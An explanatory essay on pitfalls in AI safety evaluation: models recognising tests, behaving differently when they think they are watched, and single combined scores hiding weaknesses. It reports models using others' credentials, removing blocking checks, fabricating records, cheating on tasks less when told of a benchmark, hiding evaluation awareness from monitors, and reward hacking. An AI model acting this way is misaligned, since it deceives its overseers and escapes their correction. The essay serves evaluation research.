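OpenAI uses AI agents as adaptive auditors of its own models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина adds in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often the problems occur in real use. Adaptive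 tests are therefore better than fixed items for finding out whether a failure is possible, but worse for comparing how often it happens under the same conditions.

### Models that recognise a test

A crossed suite varies the form of each request, but every version is still part of a test, so the suite can miss failures that occur only when a model does not detect a test. Suppose a model refuses all harmful requests that it identifies as tests and grants half of the others. If it identifies every item in the suite as a test, it will refuse all the requests in all five forms. Its flip rate will be zero, and repeated runs will give the same result.

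The sandbagging check that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues proposed would probably miss this model as well, because the check looks for unlikely patterns of passes and failures, and this model passes everything.

Evaluation awareness need not make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models heeded warnings in an OpenAI agent test and in similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, which also reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

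The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt to test this. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, but stating the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases match real ones only approximately, and the sample is small, with six models from one company.

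*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an independent test of Anthropic's models, found a large effect in the more familiar direction. peralice gave agents a task that they could complete by cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and this result comes from one task. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

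Other evidence is mixed too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which awareness had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models and another in which it raised refusal rates for Kimi K2.5. It also cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to ability tests. In a crossed suite, this difference could distort refusals while leaving ordinary answers accurate, so the two would seem less closely related than they are.

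A model may also recognise some forms of test more often than others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SG-Bench, Qwen3.5-27B wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated for 13.0% of plain harmful requests, 29.5% of jailbreaks and 1.0% of multiple-choice items. If the imaginary model above recognised tests at these rates, it would respond safely to about 57% of the plain requests, 65% of the jailbreaks and 51% of the multiple-choice items. A researcher might conclude that it resists jailbreaks better than plain requests, when the only difference is how often it recognised the test.

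These rates are probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute results for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of the test fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. Models may therefore mention tests less often even as they get better at recognising them.

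When a model recognises an evaluation without saying so, current methods cannot reliably detect this from its internal activity. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared. None of the three families of methods did consistently better than chance, although the model relied on conspicuous cues that should have made the task fairly easy.

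Anthropic uses internal evidence in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's judge found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

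The best available remedy is to compare the suite's results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Researchers can also run the same items with no stated purpose, with the correct purpose and with a wrong one. If the score changes a lot, it is a poor guide to behaviour outside the test. Making the items more realistic helps only partly. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that even simulations built from real conversations can be recognisable as tests because the simulated tools reply inconsistently.

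Outsiders rarely have the usage records needed for such a comparison. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot that would give its staff access to some of this evidence. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff will work at OpenAI and review how well the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking.

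### One combined score

A suite with four kinds of item and five forms produces 20 cells, and its users will want a single number. Suppose the number is the average of accuracy on ordinary tasks and refusals of harmful requests, both in per cent:

old model: (70 + 96) / 2 = 83
new model: (90 + 84) / 2 = 87.

The score rises by four points, while the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse rises from 4% to 16%. Giving refusals more weight doesn't solve the problem. The new model still scores higher unless refusals make up at least 62.5% of the score, and a larger gain in accuracy would raise that threshold. Using the lower of the two results as the score doesn't help either, because the lower result rises from 70 to 84.

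Real models also improve in one respect and get worse in another. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on two new models. They were OpenAI's most capable released models for cybersecurity, but the company had to adjust how they refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before.

Averaging scores from different safety tests hides which tests each model does well on. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for avoiding reward hacking, led by GPT-6.2 Astra with a reward-hacking rate of 0.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against hidden malicious instructions, which succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. The hidden-instruction test matters more to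 a company whose agents read email from strangers, and the reward-hacking test matters more to one whose agents write code that is checked automatically.

Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes. Someone choosing among hundreds of models may need to exclude the worst quickly. For a decision about one model, requiring a minimum score in each cell is safer than using an average, because a higher score in one cell cannot make up for a shortfall in another. If a buyer requires at least 65% accuracy and 95% refusals, the old model in the example passes and the new one fails.
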